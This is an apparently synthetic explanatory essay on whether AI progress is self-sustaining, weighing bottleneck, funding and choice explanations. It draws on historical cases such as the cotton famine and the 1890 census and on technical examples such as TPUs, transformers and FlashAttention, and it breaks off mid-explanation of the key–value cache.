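# Is AI progress self-sustaining? Data and processing bottlenecks, money and choice as drivers of AI development

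## What would it mean for AI progress to sustain itself?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what AI systems can do, such as answering questions correctly, writing software and finishing longer jobs without help. It has been fast since the early 2010s, and people disagree about what keeps it going.

One explanation is that technical obstacles themselves drive progress. Developers run into a bottleneck, the input or step that currently limits overall progress, so improving anything else helps little. They therefore focus their effort and invention on it. Once someone finds a way past it, systems grow until they hit the next limit. If this is right, solving each problem leads to the next one, and AI progress needs no push from outside.

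In two rival explanations, funding or deliberate choice drives AI progress, rather than obstacles. In the first, AI advances because investors and governments pay for ever more computing power, and their money would buy progress whichever obstacle came next. In the second, AI advances because particular people decide to build it, and it would slow or change course if they decided otherwise.

Such arguments are hard to settle. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, complained that theories about the pace and drivers of AI were "rarely specified in enough detail to enable systematic evaluation". Much of the debate still has this problem, so it helps to begin with what goes into an AI system.

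### How chips, text and algorithms become capability

A modern AI model needs computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the core process as training a predictor on a very large body of data. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, because all of these help with prediction.

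This stage is called pretraining. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches Anthropic's models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

A common rule of thumb links the inputs to pretraining:

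training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model ten times larger, trained on ten times more text, takes about a hundred times more arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these inputs, estimates on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Algorithms have also improved. *But won't we run out of data*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes an estimate that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency grows roughly 2.8 times a year. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows about fourteenfold a year on these figures. This is only a rough guide because the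 two estimates cover different periods.

Epoch AI calls the story of AI progress "dominated by scale", and its dashboard data show why the funding view is attractive. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, far less than the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Most of the growth in compute therefore has to come from using more chips and running them for longer, which takes more money.

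The inputs also affect each other, so it is hard to give each a fixed share of the credit for progress. Brundage pointed out that software for spreading work over many machines makes large clusters useful, and that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner.

### Three different data-processing bottlenecks

The phrase "data-processing bottleneck" covers several troubles that have little in common.

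Data overload is when more data arrives than people or existing software can process. For example, a hospital may produce more scans than its radiologists can read. This is a problem for the people who hold the data, and it gives them a reason to want AI.

People who build or run AI models face a processing limit when they have too little computing power, memory or bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processors) for the models they want. They can buy more hardware or find methods that need less of it.

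In a data shortage, developers have the computing power but too little good training data to make use of it. A data shortage and data overload can occur at the same hospital. Its scans may pile up unread while a developer who wants to train a model to read them cannot get enough scans with reliable diagnoses.

Easing one of these bottlenecks can create another. Under the rule of thumb above, a developer who gets a hundred times more compute and wants to scale the model and text together must find ten times more text. The effect of one kind of bottleneck on AI research is therefore poor evidence about the effects of the others. A rapid increase in scans might create a market for AI without helping anyone learn how to train a model on less data.

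### Who makes the claim, and about what

Hardly anyone defends the bottleneck explanation in pure form. Zhao, Li and Zhang (2026) come close in *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use*. Their paper is mainly about how people should check what AI tells them, and its philosophical starting point is Mao Zedong's essays on practice and contradiction, but it also offers an account of why AI develops. They argue that a model's limitations become real problems only when people ask something of it. When users demand accuracy, false statements become an engineering problem, and when users demand speed, so does the cost of running the model.

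Each solution then creates new problems. Because a model's knowledge goes out of date, developers let models look up documents before answering, and then had to deal with irrelevant documents and work out how to rank them. Long-term memory fixed forgetfulness but brought privacy problems and polluted memories. The pressure to improve comes from users. The paper says that "AI develops because people are dissatisfied with it" and expressly denies that the model has any drive of its own.

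Zhao and colleagues make a claim about the direction of progress, meaning which problems people work on and which methods they end up with. They give examples but no measurements, and they leave open how much capability arrives per year, so the sequence they describe could unfold over two years or twenty.

The same caution applies to induced innovation, the economists' term for invention directed at saving an input that has become scarce or expensive. A memory shortage may lead a hundred engineers to work on memory-saving methods. If they would otherwise have made equally large gains elsewhere, the shortage changed what they invented but not the overall pace of progress.

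Progress can also speed up in some areas but not others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. An index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no such acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions.

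The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that running out of data would slow AI companies "for only as long as it takes to invent new methods" that use data better. Human beings learn from far less data than AI models do and run on about 100 watts, so the supplement concludes that neither data nor electricity can be a fundamental barrier to intelligence. It also argues that talent and private money are now directed at each obstacle on a scale that earlier AI research never had. The "AI winters" of the 1970s to 1990s came when public funders tired of poor results, whereas today's companies have paying customers. The supplement concedes that AI techniques could still run into a barrier of some sort.

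The proof of possibility supports the claim about speed less than it seems to. Birds showed people that flight was possible for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. The claim therefore rests on the talent and the money, which makes the argument partly an explanation based on funding. The obstacle determines where the money goes, and that money then removes it.

### Three meanings of "self-sustaining"

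Self-sustaining AI progress can mean progress that keeps its pace with no growth in the money, chips or staff supplied from outside. This is the most demanding sense in technical terms, and the unqualified phrase "self-sustaining progress" is best kept for it. If progress also speeds up under that condition, it is self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson (2026) addresses this in *Updates from METR report*, asking whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to accelerate "even holding compute fixed". In this loop, more capable models do more AI research, which makes the models more capable still. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

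Others mean that progress is self-financing, as when a company sells access to one model and spends the proceeds on training a better one. Such progress may still need more chips and more money from customers every year, and both come from outside.

A third meaning is that progress continues whatever any one person, company or government decides. Some of the people closest to the work assume that decisions do matter and that companies can hold back. Pachocki, in Kaplan's summary, has proposed that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and that each hold back at a limit until it reaches a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

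AI progress can be self-sustaining in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a laboratory runs on a fixed grant, with the same chips and staff every year, and its own models find improvements fast enough to keep the pace steady. Its progress is self-sustaining technically but not financially, because the laboratory sells nothing and its donor could close it at any time.

If the improvements in the story came only from buying more chips each year, with sales of the last model paying for them, progress would finance itself. But it would slow if chip deliveries stopped growing, and the owner could still shut the laboratory down. If instead ten governments each ran a loss-making laboratory and raised its chip budget every year for fear of the other nine, no single government could end progress by pulling out. But progress would not finance itself, and it would depend entirely on growing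 budgets.

### Measuring progress

Claims about pace need a measure of capability, and researchers mostly rely on three.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training; lower is better. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each true token)

Perplexity, the other common measure, is the exponential of the loss. A model that gives every true token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options each time. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since.

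Loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much capability growth this measure misses in models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as among the best such models overall. Loss is even harder to compare across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

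The scores of 127 and 149 come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, and a statistical model uses the overlaps to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

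A high score on the index does not guarantee good work in an office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest index scores.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures AI capability by task length. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes, which measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model can run by itself.

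The trend in this measure is more reliable than the individual readings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

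Agreement between two of these measures is weaker evidence than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers and test designers respond to each other, so a speed-up that appears in both ECI and time horizon may come from a flaw the two measures share.

### What would have happened otherwise?

To credit a factor with AI progress, we have to ask what would have happened without it, because an upward trend alone doesn't show why progress happened. Would the same researchers have got as far on a constant budget? If one company had declined to build a system, would a competitor have built it a few months later?

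A bottleneck slows progress by definition, so removing it speeds progress up at first. A bottleneck can speed up progress overall only if it leads people to invent something they would otherwise have invented later or not at all, and if the invention saves more time than the bottleneck took. Suppose a chip shortage delays a developer by six months, and its engineers respond by finding a method that saves a year. If nobody would have found the method without the shortage, the developer ends up six months ahead. If a competitor with plenty of chips was about to publish the same method anyway, the developer lost six months and gained nothing from the shortage.

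Researchers can't rerun history to test whether a factor caused a change, so they look for cases where it was missing or arrived at a different time. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made such a comparison in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. The rate at which Anthropic's models gained ECI points roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people credited AI coding agents, programs that write and test software largely by themselves, with speeding up the company's research. But OpenAI's rate had roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could account for both increases if it reached Anthropic later. The comparison shows that a jump of this size can happen without coding agents, though they may still have contributed at Anthropic.

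The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss can be interpreted the same way. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that one of its executives described the model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Ordinary human work that was delayed and then used all at once could have caused the sudden fall, whether or not AI had sped up the research. gw doesn't claim that this happened, but argues that it should be ruled out before accepting a more dramatic explanation.

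## Does having too much data to handle lead to better machines for handling it?

Economists and historians debated whether obstacles cause inventions long before anyone applied the question to AI. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks used induced innovation to explain why so many European inventions saved labour. Capital had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive.

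Another economist, W. E. G. Salter, pointed out a gap in the theory. A firm's owners want to reduce its total costs and don't care which cost falls. Even when wages rise, an invention that saves £100 of coal is worth as much as one that saves £100 of labour. Higher wages therefore give inventors no special reason to work on labour-saving machines.

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, looked at factory production to explain why engineers attack one problem before another. Firms always want to cut costs, so that wish can't explain the order. Engineers notice the part of the process that holds up the rest. In the early 1890s, for example, bicycle makers began shaping the outside of wheel hubs with a fast forming tool. Their drills still worked slowly on the inside, so they couldn't get the full benefit until they adopted a drill that carried oil to its cutting edge,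 which gunmakers already used on barrels. Rosenberg called such imbalances "focusing devices", and he also applied the term to strikes, wartime blockades and accidents, because all of them direct people's attention to one problem.

Solving a problem with a machine can improve it far more than the problem required. Around 1900, a new steel allowed cutting tools to run at 80 to 100 feet per minute, up from about 20. Existing lathes couldn't stand the strain, and while redesigning them engineers came up with gears that let an operator change speed by shifting a lever. Still, Rosenberg concluded only that "new constraints have sometimes proven beneficial". He thought nobody yet understood invention well enough to say when they would, and he warned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves.

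The historian Thomas Hughes had a similar idea about whole technological systems, such as electricity networks. He used "reverse salient", a term for a part of a battle line that has fallen behind, to describe any component, including an organisation, that lags behind the rest of a system and holds it back. Dedehayir (2009), in *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept*, traces the idea to Hughes's 1983 history of electrification and adds that a slow component becomes a reverse salient only when somebody wants more from the system than it currently delivers.

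Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gives the gyrocompass as an example. Shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, and both changes disturbed the magnetic compass. Naval guns could also fire further than before, so a compass error caused a bigger miss. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and other inventors had produced a compass that relied on the Earth's rotation instead of its magnetism.

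Hughes concluded from this that, generally, improving one component often causes trouble in another, so inventors have work to do for as long as people keep making improvements. That is close to the claim that AI's obstacles generate its progress. But in the compass case, the improvements depended on research money from a naval arms race. Hughes also thought that opportunities for invention disappear once a system reaches equilibrium.

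### Need without know-how

By the 1970s several studies had concluded that market demand is the main cause of innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed these studies and found their conclusions seriously flawed. Most of the studies defined demand so broadly that it included many other influences. If "demand" covers anything anyone might want, every successful invention meets a demand, and the theory can't explain why one invention arrived and another didn't. Mowery and Rosenberg argued that innovation depends on what scientists and engineers can do as well as on what people want.

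Medicine shows how long a need can go unmet. People have always wanted to avoid pain and keep their children alive. Yet Mokyr (1997) argues in *Induced Technical Innovation and Medical History* that doctors in 1850 were little better at preventing or curing disease than doctors in the time of Galen, a physician in ancient Rome. Edward Jenner introduced smallpox vaccination in 1798, but nobody prevented another disease the same way for almost a century. Mokyr's explanation is that a society can only choose among the techniques its existing knowledge makes possible. The more people know about a subject, the better they can respond when circumstances change.

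It also matters whether the people who have the problem can solve it. Rosenberg suggested that focusing devices worked better in factories than on farms because the mechanic who noticed a fault in a machine often knew how to fix it. A farmer with a failing crop usually didn't, and had to wait for agricultural colleges and for sciences such as genetics and soil chemistry. People with too much data are often like the farmer. A radiologist with a backlog of scans understands the problem but can't build a program that reads them.

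### How British inventors responded to the cotton famine

The American Civil War created something close to an experiment. In 1860, British mills got 77 percent of their cotton from the southern United States and 17 percent from India. When war broke out in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports, and output in the British cotton industry fell by as much as half. Mill owners turned to Indian cotton, which was still available but was dirty, had short fibres and was hard to separate from its seeds.

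Hanlon examined what inventors did next in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (2014 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2015). Hanlon collected British patent records for 1855 to 1876 and compared the three types of machinery that mattered most for Indian cotton with 19 other types for preparing and spinning fibre. The three were gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the compressed fibre; and devices that remove dirt during carding, a later cleaning step. The whole industry went through the same war, but only these three types were especially useful for Indian cotton, so the other 19 give an idea of how patenting would have gone if mills had not switched to it.

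Before the war, the three types made up 4 to 6 percent of patents in this group. Their share rose above 15 percent during the war, peaked in 1863 and had fallen to 6 percent by 1867. Hanlon's regression implies that patents for them roughly tripled relative to the others, and the result holds under a deliberately conservative statistical test.

Many patents are worthless, so Hanlon looked for signs that these inventions were useful. Patent holders had to pay a fee after three years to keep a patent in force, and fewer than one in five did. The number of renewed patents also rose sharply for the three types, although this result is less certain under the conservative test. The machine maker Dobson & Barlow had sold no gins just before the war, then went through four designs in about four years. Hanlon also estimates that mills wasted 22 percent of their Indian cotton in 1862 and between 15.5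 and 17.9 percent by 1866–68.

These results don't fit the simplest version of Hicks's theory. American cotton had become scarce, but inventors did not concentrate on making each bale of it go further. They built machines for the cotton that had become relatively plentiful. Hanlon explains this with a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In the model, the value of a new machine design for one kind of cotton is

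V = β × p^(1/α) × Z / r

where Z is the quantity of that cotton, p is the price of the cloth made from it, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants. If more Indian cotton arrives, Z rises, because there is more cotton for the new machines to process. But mills also make more cloth from Indian cotton, so p falls, and a design that helps to make that cloth becomes less valuable. Which effect wins depends on how easily one kind of cotton can replace the other. If they are close enough substitutes, the price falls only a little, and inventors do best by working on the plentiful kind.

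This makes the cotton famine a better comparison for data overload than it may seem. People could get large amounts of Indian cotton but lacked good machinery to process it, much as with a pile of unread scans.

Hanlon's study is strong evidence about the direction of invention but much weaker evidence about its speed. Patents for preparing and spinning fibre rose overall during the war, but patents for weaving and finishing cloth did not, and neither did patents across all other technologies. Patent counts also can't show what the inventors of the new gins would have worked on in peacetime. The surge ended within a couple of years of the war, and if solving the problems of Indian cotton led to a longer chain of inventions, these patents don't show it.

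The timing supports Mokyr's point about knowledge. Patents for removing dirt during carding rose first, while gin patents did not peak until 1863–64. British firms had long experience with carding machines and could often modify existing ones. They knew much less about gins, and many of the gin patents were for entirely new machines.

### The census of 1890

The US census is an early case of data overload. The 1880 census counted about 50 million people. Clerks tallied the answers largely by hand, and the work took most of the decade. Officials expected more than 60 million people in 1890 and had reason to fear that they would still be working on one census when the next began.

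Herman Hollerith, a young engineer, worked on the 1880 census. John Shaw Billings, the physician in charge of its statistics on births and deaths, suggested to him that a machine ought to do the tallying. In Hollerith's system, a clerk punched a card for each person, and the position of each hole stood for an answer such as age, sex or birthplace. An operator then pressed a set of pins against the card. Where there was a hole, a pin passed through into a small cup of mercury, closing an electrical circuit that moved a counter forward by one.

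The Census Office held a competition to choose a method for the 1890 census. Hollerith and two rivals, who used hand-sorted slips and tokens, processed the 1880 records from part of St Louis. Hollerith took about 72.5 hours to transfer the records to cards, while each rival took more than 100 hours for the equivalent step. Tabulating took Hollerith 5.5 hours and the faster rival about 44.5. The Census Office rented Hollerith's machines, so the federal government paid for both the contest and the machines' first large-scale use.

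In this case the overload clearly came first, and it helped create a new technology. Hollerith's business later became part of the company that took the name International Business Machines (IBM) in 1924 and went on to become a leading computer maker. But the need for faster counting was not enough by itself. Hollerith had applied for his first patent in 1884, years before the competition, and he could draw on existing electrical equipment and the punched cards that already controlled looms. The competition let the government choose a machine he had already largely developed.

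The contest also shows how quickly a bottleneck can move. Hollerith was about eight times as fast as his nearest rival at tabulating, but only about twice as fast over the whole job, because punching the cards took 93 percent of his time.

### Four overloads from the age of AI

Americans wrote nearly 50 billion cheques in 1995. Banks had been printing account numbers in machine-readable magnetic ink since around 1960, but customers wrote the amounts by hand and clerks had to type them in. At Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, Yann LeCun and colleagues had been working since the late 1980s on reading handwritten digits with neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting their parameters. LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner wrote in a 1998 paper that banks considered an automatic reader worth having once it could read half of all cheques with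 fewer than 1 percent errors and leave the rest to clerks. Their system met that standard. The equipment maker NCR began installing it in banks in 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

Banks were overloaded with cheques decades before the method existed. AT&T, which owned NCR for part of the 1990s, paid for the research, and banks paid for the finished product. LeCun's design, the convolutional network, looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image. It contributed to later AI, but only after a long gap in which many AI researchers lost interest in neural networks. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a much larger convolutional network, which they trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two graphics cards made for video games. That success persuaded technology companies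 to invest heavily in neural networks. Banks still had billions of cheques to read throughout the gap, but neither the photographs nor the graphics cards were produced to meet that need.

At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second. Recording one crossing takes roughly a megabyte, so keeping every crossing from one of the large detectors would take about 40 terabytes of storage a second. Custom electronics therefore select about 100,000 crossings a second, and computers then keep at most a few thousand of those.

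At CERN, the ability to process data came first and allowed physicists to produce more of it. The bottleneck explanation puts these in the opposite order. Physicists had used electronic circuits to select particle events since around 1930, and they planned the collider's selection system along with its detectors. They could choose such a high collision rate because they already knew how to discard most of the data.

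Machine learning has since improved the selection. In 2024, for example, CMS, one of the collider's experiments, began using a small neural network that flags unusual collisions in well under a microsecond. Governments pay for this work through CERN and national research agencies. The networks have to be tiny and fast, and they have had little visible influence on the leading general models, which are far larger.

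A different overload at CERN had far more effect on language models. In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee proposed a system of linked documents because the laboratory kept losing track of information about its projects as staff came and went. His proposal led to the World Wide Web, and web pages later supplied much of the text companies used to train language models, though he had not intended this.

Astronomers also created their overload on purpose. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, photographs the southern sky repeatedly and collects about 20 terabytes of data a night. Software compares each image with an earlier one and issues an alert for anything that has moved or changed in brightness. The designers planned for up to 10 million alerts a night, far more than astronomers could follow up with other telescopes.

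Astronomers therefore began preparing years ahead. From 2018 they practised on a smaller stream of alerts from a survey telescope in California, and they held a public contest to classify simulated Rubin observations. The winner, Kyle Boone, combined two well-established statistical methods. The US government paid for most of the observatory, and the software billionaires Charles Simonyi and Bill Gates made early donations. Astronomers have borrowed a good deal from general machine learning, but their alert-sorting software has made no obvious contribution to the leading general models.

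Project Maven, a programme at the US Department of Defense, comes closest to a direct test of whether data overload leads to invention. In 2009, American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded about 24 years' worth of video. Analysts could not watch it all, and senior officers complained openly. Yet the Pentagon did not set up Maven until April 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work ordered a team to use AI to identify objects in drone footage.

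The department had an urgent need and a huge budget for those eight years, but it lacked software that could recognise objects reliably. That software came mainly from university researchers and internet companies working on ordinary photographs after 2012. Once the method existed, Maven's team was able to field a first version by the end of 2017. Google, one of the government's paid contractors on the project, announced in June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested, that it would not renew its contract when it ran out in 2019. The data overload made the department a customer for image recognition, but there is no sign that Maven's work on drone video contributed much to the general models that followed.

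### The overloads that left no story

These famous cases probably make the overload explanation look stronger than it is, because people write histories of problems that somebody solved (survivorship bias). Suppose 100 organisations have more data than they can process. Ten get a new kind of machine, 40 hire more clerks, 30 look at a sample, and 20 let the data pile up. A historian who studies only the ten machines will find an overload behind every one, even though only one overload in ten led to a new machine.

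Some of the research on demand contains the same mistake. AcaWiki's *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, a summary of the review by Mowery and Rosenberg, lists it among their criticisms as "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome the study is supposed to explain. Researchers who start with successful innovations and look back for a need will nearly always find one.

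Rosenberg mentions one clear failure in a footnote. In the sixteenth century, armourers tried to keep up with firearms by making heavier armour. One suit from 1588 weighed more than 100 pounds even without the leg pieces. By the middle of the next century, infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. The armourers had an obvious problem and customers who would have paid well for a solution, but they never found one.

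To avoid the bias, researchers need to choose their cases before they know the outcomes. Hanlon's study does this fairly well, because the blockade would have hit British mills whether or not anybody invented a better gin. For data overload, researchers would need to list organisations that were falling behind at some date and then follow all of them. The census and cheque cases show that an overload can help bring about a new machine, but without that kind of evidence researchers can't tell how often it does.

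### When one bottleneck gives way to another

Scientists who use AI now face a version of Hollerith's card-punching problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble (2026) notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu. The study concludes that as some stages of research become easier, bottlenecks move to later stages.

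A backlog can grow even while research speeds up. If a laboratory produces 12 hypotheses a month and tests 10, its backlog grows by 2 a month. If with AI it produces 24 and tests 11, the backlog grows by 13 a month, although the laboratory is testing more than before and has more ideas to choose from. But if testing was already the slowest step, doubling the number of ideas will add few discoveries. The survey relies on scientists' accounts of their own work, and it can't show how their backlogs would have changed without AI.

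Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research-related messages. Experiments are harder to speed up this way, and Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping less in the laboratory.

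So relieving one bottleneck can expose another, as the bottleneck explanation predicts, but that doesn't mean anyone will remove the new one. A biologist with 200 promising hypotheses may need more laboratory space, more technicians or a robot that can run experiments overnight, and somebody has to pay for them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats checking AI-generated ideas as an urgent question for policymakers and science funders. Codreanu and colleagues expect AI's effect on science to depend partly on investment in removing the new bottlenecks.

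## Have shortages of computing power and memory produced better AI methods?

Engineers who notice that an AI model trains too slowly or runs out of memory often know how to fix the problem, as Rosenberg's factory mechanics did. If obstacles produce progress anywhere in AI, processing limits are a good place to look for it.

### A chip for voice search

In 2013 Google was starting to recognise speech with neural networks. Its engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, running those networks would require data centres with twice the capacity. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company then set out to build a chip that would run neural networks at ten times the performance per dollar of graphics processing units (GPUs), the video-game chips that researchers were already using.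 Google designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and installed it in its data centres within 15 months.

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. The TPU does this with a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The model's parameters stay in place while the input data moves from unit to unit, so the chip needs to access memory less often. It also works with 8-bit whole numbers, which take far less energy to multiply than the longer numbers used in training. The TPU ran Google's networks about 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and ordinary processors of the time.

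Google's engineers had been discussing special chips since 2006, but had decided against them because the few programs that would benefit could run for free on spare capacity in the data centres. The company agreed to pay for a chip in 2013, when it feared a shortage of processing power. That is good evidence that a processing limit can cause an invention, although Google needed the chip only because neural networks had become useful, and one built in 2006 would have had few uses.

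Memory often limited the new chip, the TPU. Four of the six programs that Jouppi and colleagues tested on it spent much of their time waiting for data. With the faster memory of a contemporary GPU, the TPU would have done about three times as much work.

### From one word at a time to all at once

Many of the language programs on those early TPUs were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises what it has read so far:

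h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, h_t is the hidden state after reading it, and f is a calculation the network learns. A computer needs the state after token 499 before it can calculate the state after token 500. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and extra processors can't reduce the number of sequential steps. A GPU can do thousands of calculations at once, but most of that capacity goes unused when the steps must happen in order. Developers could train on many texts in parallel, but with long texts they soon ran out of memory.

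Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the chain. Their design, the transformer, relies on a calculation called attention. The model turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it takes:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

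Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts the scores for each token into weights that add up to one. In "the dogs that chased the cat were tired", for example, the query for "were" might match the key for "dogs" most closely. During training the developer already has the whole text, so the computer can work on every position at once. A transformer runs several of these attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values.

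The smaller of the paper's two transformers took 12 hours to train on eight GPUs. It scored 27.3 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Google's earlier recurrent system scored 24.6 and took about seven times as much computation to train.

The processing limit clearly came first here, and Vaswani and colleagues gave it as a reason for their design. They also mention three earlier networks built to reduce the number of sequential steps, so several groups were already working on the problem. But recurrent networks had always worked one step at a time, and this became a serious handicap only after researchers had cheap chips that could do thousands of things at once. The bottleneck appeared because parallel computing had become plentiful, much as the faster cutting steel of 1900 exposed the weakness of the lathes.

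The transformer also created a new demand for computing power, because attention compares every pair of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about a million comparisons, and one of 100,000 tokens needs about 10 billion.

### FlashAttention and slow memory

Researchers spent several years trying to reduce that computation with approximations, such as skipping most of the pairs. Many of these methods cut the arithmetic but ran no faster. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) found that the main delay came from memory access. GPUs had become so fast at arithmetic that they spent most of their time waiting for data from memory.

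Nvidia's A100, a leading GPU at the time, has 40 to 80 gigabytes (GB) of main memory and a total of about 20 megabytes (MB) of memory beside its processing units. The smaller memory is roughly ten times as fast. A standard attention program wrote the full table of scores to main memory, read it back to turn the scores into weights, wrote the weights to main memory, and then read them back.

FlashAttention divides the work into blocks that fit in the small memory, so it never has to store the full table. The difficulty is that softmax needs a total over all the tokens before it can give any one of them a final weight. For a single query, the result is

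output = Σ e^(s_i) v_i / Σ e^(s_i)

where s_i is the score of token i and v_i is its value. The program gets around the difficulty by adding up the top and bottom of this fraction one block at a time. It rescales the running totals as it goes, to stop the exponentials from growing too large, and ends up with the exact answer. Training needs the weights again at a later stage, and FlashAttention simply recalculates them, because that is quicker than fetching them.

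In one test on a medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2, arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but traffic to and from the main memory fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, puts the usual speed-up at two to three times. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the text length.

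Dao and colleagues used two techniques already well established in other areas of computing. People had worked hard to speed up attention before, but many of them had tried to reduce arithmetic when they should have reduced memory traffic. An obstacle can direct people's efforts, as Rosenberg thought, but they may still work on the wrong part of it.

### How much memory a long conversation takes

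A transformer can process a finished text all at once, but it has to write new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. To avoid repeating work, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token in a key–value cache. It then reads the whole cache each time it writes another token. The size of the cache is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per number

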